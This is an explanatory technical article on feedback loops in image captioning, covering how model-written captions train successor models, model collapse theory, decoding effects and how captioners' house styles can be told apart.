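# Feedback Loops in Image Captioning: When Models Write the Captions Their Successors Train On

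## How model-written captions become training data

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in words. These descriptions inform readers, and they also serve as training data for models that generate, search and interpret images. Such models train on collections of hundreds of millions or billions of image-text pairs, each a picture with some text attached. Until 2023, people wrote most of that text. Since then, developers have given much of the work to captioners, which are models that take an image or video and write a description of it. A captioner's output is called a synthetic caption, and recaptioning means replacing or supplementing a dataset's existing text with synthetic captions. A successor is any model trained on synthetic captions, whether or not the same organisation built the captioner.

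*Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) dates the shift to model-written captions to DALL-E 3, which OpenAI trained on long ones and released in 2023. By June 2026, most models that generate images from text had used model-written captions in training, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Some models trained this way can also write captions, and some of those captions have been used to train further models.

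### Alt-text and its faults

The cheapest source of image-text pairs is the web, where a page's author can add alt-text to each image. Alt-text is a short text in the page's code that screen readers read aloud for people who cannot see the image. It supplied the captions in LAION, the web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, an early open text-to-image model.

Alt-text makes poor training material, mostly through no fault of the people who write it. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) cites guidance from W3C, the body that sets web standards, that alt-text should convey an image's meaning and intent, which need not be a literal description. The alt-text of a portrait may name the sitter and the photographer but leave out the clothes, the pose and the background. Some alt-text is unrelated to its image. In one of the paper's examples, a plate of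 Indian food beside a glass of wine carries the text "Black Bedroom Furniture Sets. Home Design Ideas". *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a large scientific model, also describes web captions as weakly aligned with their images and full of semantic noise.

Alt-text can include information from outside the image, which a captioner often lacks. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) includes a bird photograph whose original text was "Western Kingbird". The synthetic caption that replaced it describes a small gray and yellow bird with a black beak on a brown branch. A model trained on that caption can learn what the bird looks like, but not the name of its species.

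### What each kind of successor learns

Three kinds of model train on captions, and each takes something different from them.

A contrastive model, of which CLIP is the best known, matches images to text using two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of pairs, computes the similarity s_ij between every image i and every caption j, and adjusts both encoders so that each image scores highest with its own caption. For each image i, training minimises −log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ), where τ is a scaling constant, plus a corresponding term for matching captions to images. CLIP therefore learns from whatever distinguishes a caption from the others in the batch, and a stock opening that every caption shares doesn't help it match them. Other systems also use CLIP's encoders. Stable Diffusion processes its prompts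 with the text encoder, and many captioners process pictures with the image encoder.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. It learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a caption from the image and the tokens before it. This trains it to reproduce everything in the captions, including their length, order, most frequent adjectives and mistakes. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common sequence. The developers first trained only a small network that joins the image encoder to the language model, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and related material, and then trained all the parts together on about a trillion tokens. Unlike the other two kinds of successor, a model trained this way can describe pictures, so it can also serve as a captioner.

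For a text-to-image model, the caption is the input and the image is the target. Most current models learn to recover a training image from a noisy version of it, using the caption as a guide, and so come to associate words with visual content. If the caption omits a dog that is in the image, the model has no word to associate with it, and if the caption mentions a dog that isn't there, the model learns to associate "dog" with an image without one.

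These models also learn the form of captions. Zeng and colleagues trained copies of one model on different blends of long and short synthetic captions and tested them on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects. The copy trained only on long captions scored 0.17, compared with 0.47 for the copy trained only on short ones. Just repeating each prompt twelve times raised the long-caption copy's score to 0.49. When a language model expanded the prompts into descriptive paragraphs, the long-caption copy scored 0.73 and the short-caption copy 0.60. The team therefore trained its final model, i1, only on long captions and added a step that rewrites each user's prompt to about the length of the captioner's text.

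### One recaptioning run

In one of the largest public recaptioning runs, Li and colleagues produced Recap-DataComp-1B from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion web images with their original text. Earlier filtering had selected these image-text pairs from a pool of 12.8 billion.

They first built a captioner modeled on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. It combined CLIP's image encoder, a small connecting network, and Meta's LLaMA-3 language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained only the connecting network at first, on 558,000 image-text pairs, then trained it together with the language model on 665,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. Afterward they did some further tuning on pairs from HQ-Edit, an image-editing dataset.

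The captioner then processed every image, using only the picture and a fixed instruction. Without the original text, it could not identify the bird as a kingbird. The instruction asked for a detailed caption and added, "Please be as descriptive as possible." Other developers use quite different prompts. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) gives one for the captioner Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which says the captioner must be absolutely accurate and must not "imagine, hallucinate or hint at" anything absent from the picture.

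Two more settings affected the text. The captioner could write at most 128 tokens, even if that cut off a sentence, and it used greedy decoding. At each step a captioner assigns every token i in its vocabulary a raw score z_i, and the token's probability is exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is the temperature. Greedy decoding, which developers also write as temperature 0, always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the model learned them, a higher one evens them out, and a lower one favours the most probable token.

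The choice of decoding method matters more for a billion captions than for one. Suppose a captioner gives "A" a 55 per cent probability of being the first word for some class of pictures, and "The" 45 per cent. Sampling at temperature 1 preserves that split in the dataset. At temperature 0.1, "A" opens about 88 per cent of the captions, and under greedy decoding it opens all of them, even though the captioner only mildly preferred it. Lower temperatures also make the output more repeatable and reduce stray words. Practice varies. The captioners in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) used greedy decoding with a 192-token limit, whereas *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports sampling the captions and using temperature 0 only for the models that extract and check their claims.

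Li and colleagues' captions averaged 49.43 in length, compared with 10.22 for the original text. Whether they were better depends on which model judges them. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, rated 10,000 captions of each kind for fluency and accuracy on a five-point scale, and the new captions averaged 4.14, compared with 3.71 for the originals. The standard CLIP model rated the new captions no closer to their images than the old ones (49.57 against 50.43), while LongCLIP, a version tuned for long text, scored the new captions 89.91 and the old ones 10.09. Li and colleagues attribute the CLIP result to that model's training on short captions. By the same reasoning, a good part of LongCLIP's ninefold gap probably reflects a bias toward longer captions.

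The team trained small text-to-image models on the old and the new captions and measured FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). With prompts written by the captioner, the new captions improved FID from 36.2 to 27.8. With ordinary human captions as prompts, they worsened it from 32.5 to 37.6, though a CLIP-based measure of agreement between prompt and image rose slightly, from 28.9 to 29.2. As with i1, the benefit came mainly when prompts matched the style of the training captions.

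### Why developers recaption

Better-controlled evidence for recaptioning comes from a study by Segalis and colleagues at Google, which isolates the effect of the text. For their method, RECAP, they asked people to write one short and one detailed caption for each of 100 images, then tuned Google's captioner PaLI on the results. PaLI captioned 10 million LAION photographs, and the team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on those photographs with an equal mix of short and long synthetic captions. A control model had the same extra training on the same photographs with the original alt-text.

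| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Control with alt-text | Trained on synthetic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 17.87 | 17.53 | 14.84 |
| Images that follow an everyday prompt, by human judgement | 29.3% | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| The same for a harder set of prompts | 15.6% | 13.2% | 22.1% |
| Object positions (higher is better) | 57.60 | 57.40 | 62.42 |

The control barely moved on most measures, so the extra training and the choice of photographs cannot account for the gain.

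Segalis and colleagues offer two explanations, with evidence for both. The first is that models train on alt-text, which is seldom the kind of plain description people type. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance from the human captions of MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, was 0.45 for alt-text, 0.18 for the short synthetic captions and 0.24 for the long ones. The second is that a model learns more from each image when the caption is fuller. Training on short captions alone gave nearly all of the improvement in FID (14.85) but barely raised the share of requested objects that appeared in the pictures, from 78.90 to 79.81. Training on long captions alone raised it to 84.59. The first explanation relies on MS-COCO as a stand-in for what users type. Its captions are tidy single sentences, much like the ones the team had asked its own raters to write, and the main tests used prompts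 from the same set.

In practice, models write the captions because human captioning costs too much. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) needed text for a public dataset of 100 million training images. They rejected alt-text because it was often missing, noisy or irrelevant. Instead, they used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which captioned the whole collection in about 1,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. A person writing one caption a minute would need about 1.7 million hours.

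The choice of captioner affects the model trained on its captions. Zeng and colleagues captioned the same images with five models from the Qwen family, trained a text-to-image model on each set of captions, and found substantial differences in how well the trained models followed prompts. Their benchmarks use vision-language models as judges, so some of the difference may come from bias in the judges toward certain kinds of text or images.

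### Chains of captioners

Developers can rarely afford to run the best captioner a billion times. Li and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4V would have raised their costs more than ten-thousandfold. Developers commonly buy a modest number of captions from an expensive model, train a cheaper captioner on them, and use the cheaper one to write most of the captions. This produces chains in which one model's captions train the next, and several such chains have been documented.

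The clearest example begins with GPT-4V. In *ShareGPT4V*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) collected about 100,000 of its captions, averaging 942 characters, using prompts that asked for world knowledge, spatial relations and, for some images, aesthetic judgements. They tuned a model called Share-Captioner on these captions and used it to write 1.2 million more. Ten volunteers compared the two models' captions on 100 images. They preferred GPT-4V 38.2 per cent of the time and Share-Captioner 35.3 per cent, and found the rest comparable. The models can also share phrasing. For a photograph of a boy at bat that was not in Share-Captioner's training data, both wrote that the spectators' presence "adds a sense of anticipation and excitement to the scene". One picture is only an illustration, but an exact ten-word match is hard to explain by the picture's content.

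Chen, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *PixArt-Σ*, replaced the LLaVA captioner used for their previous text-to-image model with Share-Captioner and ran it over 33 million images, keeping some of the original text in the mix. OpenAI's GPT-4V thus helped shape the training text of a Huawei image generator indirectly, through Share-Captioner. *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (2026) lists both the GPT-4V set and the Share-Captioner set as training data for new vision-language models, more than two years after the sets were released.

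A second chain runs through Recap-DataComp-1B. Li and colleagues say only that the 558,000 pairs in their captioner's first training stage came from LAION and two smaller web collections, CC and SBU. Chen, Li and colleagues, comparing caption datasets, list a set of the same size from the same three sources and say BLIP, a captioner from 2022, wrote its captions. The match leaves little doubt that BLIP's captions helped train the captioner that described 1.3 billion images. Li and colleagues then trained new CLIP and text-to-image models on the recaptioned images. BLIP's captions averaged only 54 characters and trained only the connector, so their direct influence on the later model's wording must have been small. Developers still routinely use the set for the first stage of training, as *CAPEval* (2026) does for both of the vision-language models it trains.

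In the current chain, Alibaba's Qwen models write the captions. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, tuned for recaptioning, rewrote the text in the web image-text pairs on which Qwen3-VL trained. Unlike the captioner of Li and colleagues, it was given each image's original text, so it could in principle keep names and places. Qwen3-VL then captioned the GPIC dataset, on which Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained a reference image generator. A larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL captioned each image for i1 up to five times. Three of i1's image collections are AI-generated, so models produced both the pictures and the captions in them.

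Qwen2.5-VL and related models also supply training captions for systems from several unrelated organisations. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) lists the largest version of Qwen2.5-VL among the captioners that rewrote Keye-VL 1.5's lower-quality image-text pairs from the web. Intern-S1-Pro's developers built their own captioner on the 32-billion-parameter version. A survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), reports that the image generator Qwen-Image uses annotations from models such as Qwen2.5-VL, and that another generator, JoyAI-Image, uses captions from Qwen3-VL.

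Closed systems are harder to trace. Zeng and colleagues note that even when leading generators have public weights, their developers mostly don't release the training data, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues say that the makers of frontier systems seldom publish training details. The documented chains come almost entirely from open research, and GPT-4V appears in them because outsiders could pay for its captions.

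## What makes captioning a feedback loop

In a caption loop, a model trained on synthetic captions writes captions that train a later model. A generation is one round, in which one model writes captions and another trains on them. In one short caption loop, Share-Captioner trained on captions from GPT-4V, then wrote captions that trained later vision-language models.

A feedback loop continues only if the model trained on the captions also writes text. A text-to-image or CLIP model therefore ends the chain, unless a new captioner includes part of it.

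### The recursion

Let x be an image and c a caption. The images come from a fixed collection. Let p_0(c|x) be the distribution of captions that people would write for image x, and q_t(c|x) the distribution that model t has learned. The first model trains on human captions, so the first training distribution r_0 is p_0. Each generation then has three steps:

1. Model t captions every image. Its decoding settings turn q_t(c|x) into d_t(c|x), the distribution that the written captions actually follow. At temperature 1 the two are the same.
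2. The developer assembles the training captions, with distribution r_t(c|x) = α d_t(c|x) + β r_{t−1}(c|x) + γ p_0(c|x). The weights add up to 1. They are the shares of new synthetic captions, captions kept from the previous round, and human captions.
3. Model t+1 trains on a finite sample from r_t, and what it learns is q_{t+1}(c|x).

The mixing rule in step 2 adapts one from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which defines it for whole datasets rather than captions of fixed images. In a pure caption loop, α is 1 and the other weights are 0.

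A perfect learner trained on unlimited captions sampled at temperature 1 would give q_{t+1} = q_t, so the distribution of captions would never change. Drift therefore has to come from decoding that favours some captions over others, a sample too small to represent the full distribution, or a learner that does not reproduce its training data exactly.

The images are an anchor, meaning a part of the loop that stays fixed even if the captions drift. But a fixed image doesn't correct a false caption by itself, because training rewards the model for predicting the caption paired with the image, whether or not that caption is true.

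### Related processes

Ordinary distillation trains a captioner that is cheaper to run on the output of a stronger one. This is a single step, so the cheaper model does not pass its errors on to another captioner. Distillation becomes part of a caption loop only when the cheaper model's captions are used to train another captioner.

Self-training with a check adds a filter between writing and training. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested how much the filter matters for plain text. They had two 7-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, write 50,000 passages per generation for ten generations, each time tuning a fresh copy of the original model on the passages they kept. In one version they kept every passage, in another a random 70 per cent, and in a third the 70 per cent that a larger model scored highest for answering questions, consistency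 and ease of summary. They then measured how reliably sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For LLaMA-2, this score started at 0.41. After ten generations it was 0.31 without a filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. Discarding text at random did almost nothing, so the benefit came from the information in the quality scores. For captions, the image is the obvious source of such information.

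In other loops, models also generate the images, so the images x change along with the captions c, and the loop loses its main anchor, the fixed images. Relays use models with fixed weights to turn pictures into text and back again. Their outputs can drift too, but no model learns from them.

### Three worked examples

The numbers in these examples are illustrations, not measurements.

Sampling captions at a temperature below 1 sharpens a captioner's preferences with each generation. If a captioner has two equally true ways to describe a kind of picture, and uses them 70 and 30 per cent of the time, sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between them to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.7, 70:30 becomes 77:23 in the captions, and the next model learns that split. Over the next four generations, the more common wording rises to 85, 92, 97 and about 99.4 per cent. Greedy decoding reaches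 100 per cent in one generation. An accuracy check would not detect this shift, because both wordings are true.

Rare terms can disappear from training captions by chance. Suppose a term has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each caption. The probability that it is missing from 10,000 sampled captions is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. If the next model has no other source for the term, the loss is permanent.

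Fixed images can make this loss less likely. If the collection has one photograph of a western kingbird and the captioner always names it, the term appears once in every generation. If there are ten such photographs and the captioner names the bird in each with a probability of 10 per cent, the expected count is the same, but there is a 35 per cent chance that the term doesn't appear at all. Greedy decoding would eliminate it immediately, because "small bird" would be the more probable choice in all ten. The risk of losing a word therefore depends on the probability the captioner assigns to it for each picture, as well as on how rare the word is overall.

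**Accumulating error.** Suppose each new model corrupts 10 per cent of the correct statements it learns from and repeats every error it inherits. After five generations, the share of correct statements is 0.9^5, so about 41 per cent are wrong. If human captions, all correct, make up half the training text in every round, the error rate of the models' own captions settles near 18 per cent. The error rate of the mixed training text is half that, about 9 per cent.

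The assumption that models inherit all errors is pessimistic, because a captioner also receives the picture and may already be able to recognise a dog. If successors inherited only half of their predecessors' errors, the arithmetic would be the same as with half human captions, and the error rate would again settle near 18 per cent. A loop's long-run accuracy therefore depends heavily on the share of errors each successor inherits.

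### Where a long chain ends

Research on human language describes this kind of loop more generally. People learn a language from others who once learned it themselves, a process called iterated learning. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out which languages a chain of such learners ends up with.

The learners follow Bayes' rule. Each has a prior, P(L), the probability it gives to language L before seeing any data. After seeing data D, it forms a posterior, P(L|D), proportional to P(D|L) × P(L). It then picks a language, uses it to produce new data, and passes that data to the next learner.

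If learners pick a language at random according to the posterior, the chain converges to the prior. When a teacher's language is drawn from the prior, the data follow the distribution that a learner with the same prior expects, so the learner's language also follows the prior. From any other starting point, each generation moves closer to the prior, as long as the chain can get from any language to any other. The original data influence the first few learners, while the prior influences every learner. Passing on more data slows the convergence but does not change where it ends.

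Griffiths and Kalish's smallest example looks much like captioning. Objects come from a fixed world, and for each one a speaker either says a word or stays silent. Two possible languages agree on half the objects, and speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time. Learners give the first language a prior probability of 60 per cent, and each sees just one labelled object. If the first speaker uses the second language, their formula gives a 36 per cent chance that a learner adopts the first language after one generation and 59 per cent after five, which is close to the prior.

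The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language. With the same numbers, the first language then prevails about 95 per cent of the time for any prior between 50 and 95 per cent, so even a slight preference comes to dominate. In this case, the amount of data and the noise in it do affect the end point.

The result matters for house style, the stable habits of wording, emphasis and structure that make one captioner's text recognisable. If captioners behaved like these learners, the influence of the people and the captioner that began a long loop would gradually fade from its captions, which would end up in the style that the underlying model learns most easily. Griffiths and Kalish count everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt as part of the prior, including data from elsewhere, so a vision-language model's prior would include habits from the text on which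 its language model trained.

Captioners probably resemble the learners who choose the most probable language more than the ones who sample. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, as a search for the most probable hypothesis. Greedy decoding adds a similar preference when the captioner generates text, by picking the most probable words. Griffiths and Kalish's learners also have an accurate model of how their teachers produce data, so they could correct for a teacher who sampled at a low temperature. A successor trained in the usual way learns the sharpened 77:23 ratio without correcting for it.

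There is some evidence that language models follow this pattern. Guo and colleagues started some chains from natural text and others from artificially regular text. The structure scores began at 0.41 and 0.52 and ended at 0.31 and 0.33, much as one would expect if both sets were converging on the same prior. Irregular verb forms also declined by 43 per cent in English. Rare forms such as "wrung" gave way to "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived. People regularise rare forms in a similar way. Guo and colleagues describe the link to Bayesian theory as a correspondence, not a proof. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to measure language models' priors, but it also cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

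### Model collapse

Machine-learning researchers studied the same kind of chain for a different reason. They worried about what would happen to future models as the web filled up with model output. Model collapse is their name for the progressive degradation of models trained over several generations on such output. Shumailov and colleagues divide it into an early stage, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, and a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety.

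They attribute it to three kinds of error. Finite samples leave things out, as in the rare-term example. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, however much data it has. The training procedure may also favour some solutions over others. In the simplest case, where each model copies the frequencies in its sample, they show that the chain must eventually produce only one outcome, because an outcome that disappears from a sample cannot return.

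Their main experiment is structured much like a caption loop. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the original text, and these continuations became the training text for the next generation. The human-written inputs stayed the same, and only the outputs passed from model to model. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced less varied text, with more of what the first model would have rated as likely, but they also produced some text that the first model never would have. When the team kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

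The models in this experiment wrote their text with beam search, a decoding method that looks for highly probable sequences, so the results combine the effects of decoding and finite samples. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) separated the two for image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. With unbiased sampling, the quality and variety of generated faces fell over the generations, and a faint cross-hatching, possibly a by-product of the model's architecture, grew more visible each time. When they sampled closer to each model's most typical output, quality held up but variety fell faster. Captioning has the same trade-off, because lowering the temperature to avoid stray words makes the current generation's text cleaner but reduces variety in the next generation.

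### Replacing captions or keeping them

Alemohammad and colleagues found that adding a fixed set of real images to each generation's training data only delayed the decline, while enough fresh real images prevented it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they argued that earlier studies had mostly discarded old data after each generation, whereas old data accumulates on the web.

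Researchers trained sequences of small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. When they replaced the previous data with each generation's output, test error rose steadily, and it rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When they instead added the output to the original stories and all earlier output, error stayed level or fell. For generated faces, accumulating data only slowed the rise in error, and the faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost glasses and accessories.

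Their mathematical argument uses linear regression and is the closest formal match to a caption loop. The inputs stay fixed, and each model writes new labels for them with some random noise. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, d the number of input features and T the number of examples. If new labels replace old ones, the error of the nth model is σ²d/(T−d−1) × n. If labels accumulate, it is σ²d/(T−d−1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), where the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. Accumulation limits the error because the ith generation's labels make up only 1/i of the dataset when they are added. If the dataset grows at the same pace but contains only the latest model's output, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

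The proof assumes that the noise averages out to zero. A captioner that gives every beach a "serene atmosphere" breaks this assumption because it adds the same thing each time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not consider this case, but their formula covers it. If every synthetic generation adds the same bias b, the total after n generations is b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) with accumulation and b × (n − 1) with replacement. After ten generations, the totals are about 1.9b and 9b. Accumulation still greatly reduces the bias, but it no longer keeps the total below a fixed limit. Keeping old captions therefore protects better against random errors than against a bias that every generation repeats.

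Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled with some randomness in every experiment and left greedy decoding, which is deterministic, for later work. They cite an analysis of self-distillation in which each model trains on the previous one's exact predictions. Repeated training first reduces overfitting, then causes underfitting, and the predictions eventually shrink to zero. Removing random noise from the labels therefore does not make a loop stable.

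Developers have limited budgets, so they can't always train on all the data that has accumulated. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this case by training each generation of models on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data. These models slowly got worse, while models trained on all the accumulated data remained stable, even though the share of real data approached zero.

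### What counts as collapse

By 2025, the disagreement was partly about what "model collapse" meant. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight meanings of the term. The table lists each meaning with an example of how it might look in a caption loop.

| Meaning of "collapse" | Example in a caption loop |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Captions soon become useless |
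| Average error rises at all | Captions are slightly worse than those of a model trained on human text |
| Average error grows without limit | Every generation is worse, with no levelling off |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | All beach pictures get nearly the same caption |
| Extra data helps less than it should | Another million captions bring little improvement |
| Distinct groups vanish or merge | Huskies and wolves get the same description |
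| Rare material disappears | "Western Kingbird" becomes "bird" |
| Invented material appears | Captions contain claims that no person would have written |

Researchers who define "collapse" differently have read the same graph in opposite ways. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a measure of error for generated faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

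Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forms of model collapse are unlikely in practice. They expect average error to stay under control as real and synthetic data accumulate, but they also expect some rare material to disappear, and they can't say how much or how fast. This is not very reassuring for captions, because a dataset can lose thousands of species, places and tools with little effect on average error.

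One of their main arguments is also weaker for captions. They say it is unrealistic to assume that all old data gets replaced, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. That is fair for web text, but recaptioning often does replace the text, as when Chandrasegaran and colleagues rejected alt-text for their 100 million images. The alt-text still exists, but it can't stabilize a model that never trains on it.

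Their argument about timescales is more useful. In the simplest model of collapse, where only finite samples cause drift, the expected time until a single outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the starting distribution. If 10,000 captions are split 70:30 between two wordings, eliminating one by chance alone would take thousands of generations, whereas sampling at a temperature of 0.7 nearly eliminates the less common one in five. For common wordings, then, decoding is a much greater concern than sample size, but chance can remove rare terms in the first generation.

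Estimates of how much real data a loop needs also vary widely. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* reports a physics study from May 2026 in which a single real data point from outside the loop always prevented collapse in simple statistical models. These findings are compatible because a model can stop improving without collapsing. A caption dataset could easily contain enough real data to prevent collapse but too much synthetic data for the model to keep improving as the dataset grows.

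### When models generate the images too

Some datasets now contain generated images with synthetic captions, including three of the collections behind i1. Gao and Li (2025) analysed a closed system of this kind in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*. Their text model assigns a probability to each of K possible texts, and their image model has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of images for each text. To update the text model, they sample N texts, generate an image from each, calculate how likely each text is to have produced each image, and average the results to get new probabilities. To update the image model, they refit each Gaussian to the images it has just generated.

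They first froze one model at a time. With the image model frozen, the text model's diversity, measured as 1 − Σp_i², falls on average until one text has all the probability, unless every text produces identical images. Each update keeps at least a fraction 1 − 1/N of the diversity on average, and the decline is very slow if images from different texts look much alike. With the text model frozen, the variety of images for each text decays exponentially, although the average image stays within a bounded distance of where it started.

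Rare texts lose image variety fastest. Each update multiplies the variety of images for text i by about 1 − (d+1)/(8(N+1)p_i), where d is the number of image dimensions and p_i is the text's probability. With seven dimensions, a text that receives 1,000 images per update loses about 0.1 per cent of its variety each time, and one that receives 100 loses about 1 per cent.

When both models update, each speeds up the other's loss of diversity. As the images for each text become more uniform, it gets easier to tell which text produced them, and the text model's loss of diversity approaches its maximum rate. As the text model concentrates on a few texts, the other texts receive fewer images, and those images lose variety sooner. Gao and Li prove that occasionally adding new texts from outside keeps the text model's diversity above a positive minimum, and that adding a fixed number of outside images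 for each text does the same for the image model.

The theorem about a frozen image model does not imply that a captioner must collapse when the pictures stay fixed, because the theorem's images change. Each round, the image model generates new ones from the texts that the text model is currently most likely to produce, so a text that becomes less likely also gets fewer pictures. In a caption loop, the kingbird photographs stay in the collection however the captioner describes them. If the same real pictures returned every round, Gao and Li's text update would become a standard statistical procedure for estimating the shares of a mixture, and would settle on the shares that best fit those pictures. Real images thus remove one cause of collapse, though sharpened wording and inherited errors remain.

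### Where captioning departs from the theory

Griffiths and Kalish assume that every learner has the same prior, uses the same method, and learns from a single teacher. Captioning breaks all three assumptions, so a chain of captioning models has no single prior to converge to. Developers switch to newer base models, chains pass from one company's models to another's, and Keye-VL's developers used several captioners at once.

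Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs*, studied language models that train on a mixture of real data and one another's text. The models learned concepts missing from their own original data, but their performance on shared tasks also became more alike. If captioners trained on one another's captions, they could similarly learn bird names from a specialist model while becoming more alike in style.

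Captioners also differ from the learners in much of the theory, which have only their training data to learn from. A captioner starts with an image encoder and a language model already trained on enormous amounts of other material, and the captions only adjust them. To the extent that this material came from people, it limits drift in the loop, and the language model may retain a word that is missing from one set of captions. The benefit is smaller if the base models train on more and more synthetic text.

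Developers also test several captioners, keep the one that performs best and filter some of its output, whereas the basic iterated-learning result assumes that no language has an advantage in being passed on. Griffiths and Kalish warn that selection could easily break the link between the prior and the end point. Selection might favour accuracy, as Guo and colleagues' quality filter did, but when another vision-language model does the judging, it may also favour whatever style that model scores highly.

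Finally, the convergence results describe what happens after many generations, but the documented caption chains have only two or three. Over so few rounds, the starting captions still matter a great deal. Slow random drift has little time to build up, but a captioner's consistent habits can pass to the first model trained on its captions.

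## The house style of a captioner and who inherits it

A captioner's house style has three parts. Wording is the words and phrases it uses often, such as "the image depicts". Selection is what it usually mentions, such as the camera angle or the colour of a jacket. Structure is the length, order and layout of its text. Two captioners can describe a photograph equally accurately and still differ in all three.

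How a successor uses captions determines how much of the captioner's style it can inherit. A vision-language model learns to write captions, so it could pick up the whole style. A text-to-image model only takes them as input, so at most it ends up working best with prompts in that style.

Style also depends on the instruction. *MONET* (2026), a text-to-image dataset, captioned the same images with four models and kept the instructions short, because phrasing can change a caption's style, length and content. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote much fuller descriptions than the others, but it had also been asked for more. To compare house styles fairly, researchers have to give every captioner the same instruction.

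### Telling captioners apart

Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on 10,000 images in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*. They took 3,000 images each from CC3M, MS-COCO and ImageNet, plus 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL each described every image once with each of three prompts, giving 30,000 captions per model. One prompt just said "Describe the image", another asked for a detailed caption, and the last asked for everything visible.

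The team then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify the captioner from the text alone. They put all the captions of an image in either the training set (80 per cent) or the test set (20 per cent), so the classifier could not succeed by remembering a picture. It identified the right captioner 99.53 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Fifteen volunteers who first studied 50 examples from three of the captioners were less accurate but still got 78 per cent right, where guessing would give 33 per cent.

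Tao and colleagues ranked two- and three-word phrases to find those that distinguish each captioner. Phrases scored higher if they were common in one captioner's text and uncommon in the others'. The phrases omit small words such as "of".

| Captioner | Some characteristic phrases | What it tends to stress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "lighting suggests", "photo taken", "composition creates" | Light and atmosphere |
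| Gemini 1.5 Pro | "overall impression", "slightly low angle", "eye level view" | Camera position |
| GPT-4o | "image depicts", "lush green", "clear blue" | The main objects, briefly |
| Qwen3-VL | "central focus", "high contrast", "shallow depth field" | The main subject and how it stands out |

The lists are a rough guide. "Handwritten digit" ranks high for GPT-4o and "white number" for Qwen3-VL mostly because of how each model describes the MNIST images, which make up a tenth of the collection. The row for Qwen3-VL matters most for current caption loops, because models from that family captioned the GPIC and i1 training images.

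Next, the team altered captions written by Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to find out which parts of the style the classifier needed. With three models to choose from, random guessing would now be right 33 per cent of the time.

| Change to the captions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Formatting removed | 99.7% |
| Words shuffled | 99.4% |
| Paraphrased by another model (six versions) | 95.6–97.9% |
| Reduced to keywords | 92.9% |
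| Letters shuffled | 34.5% |

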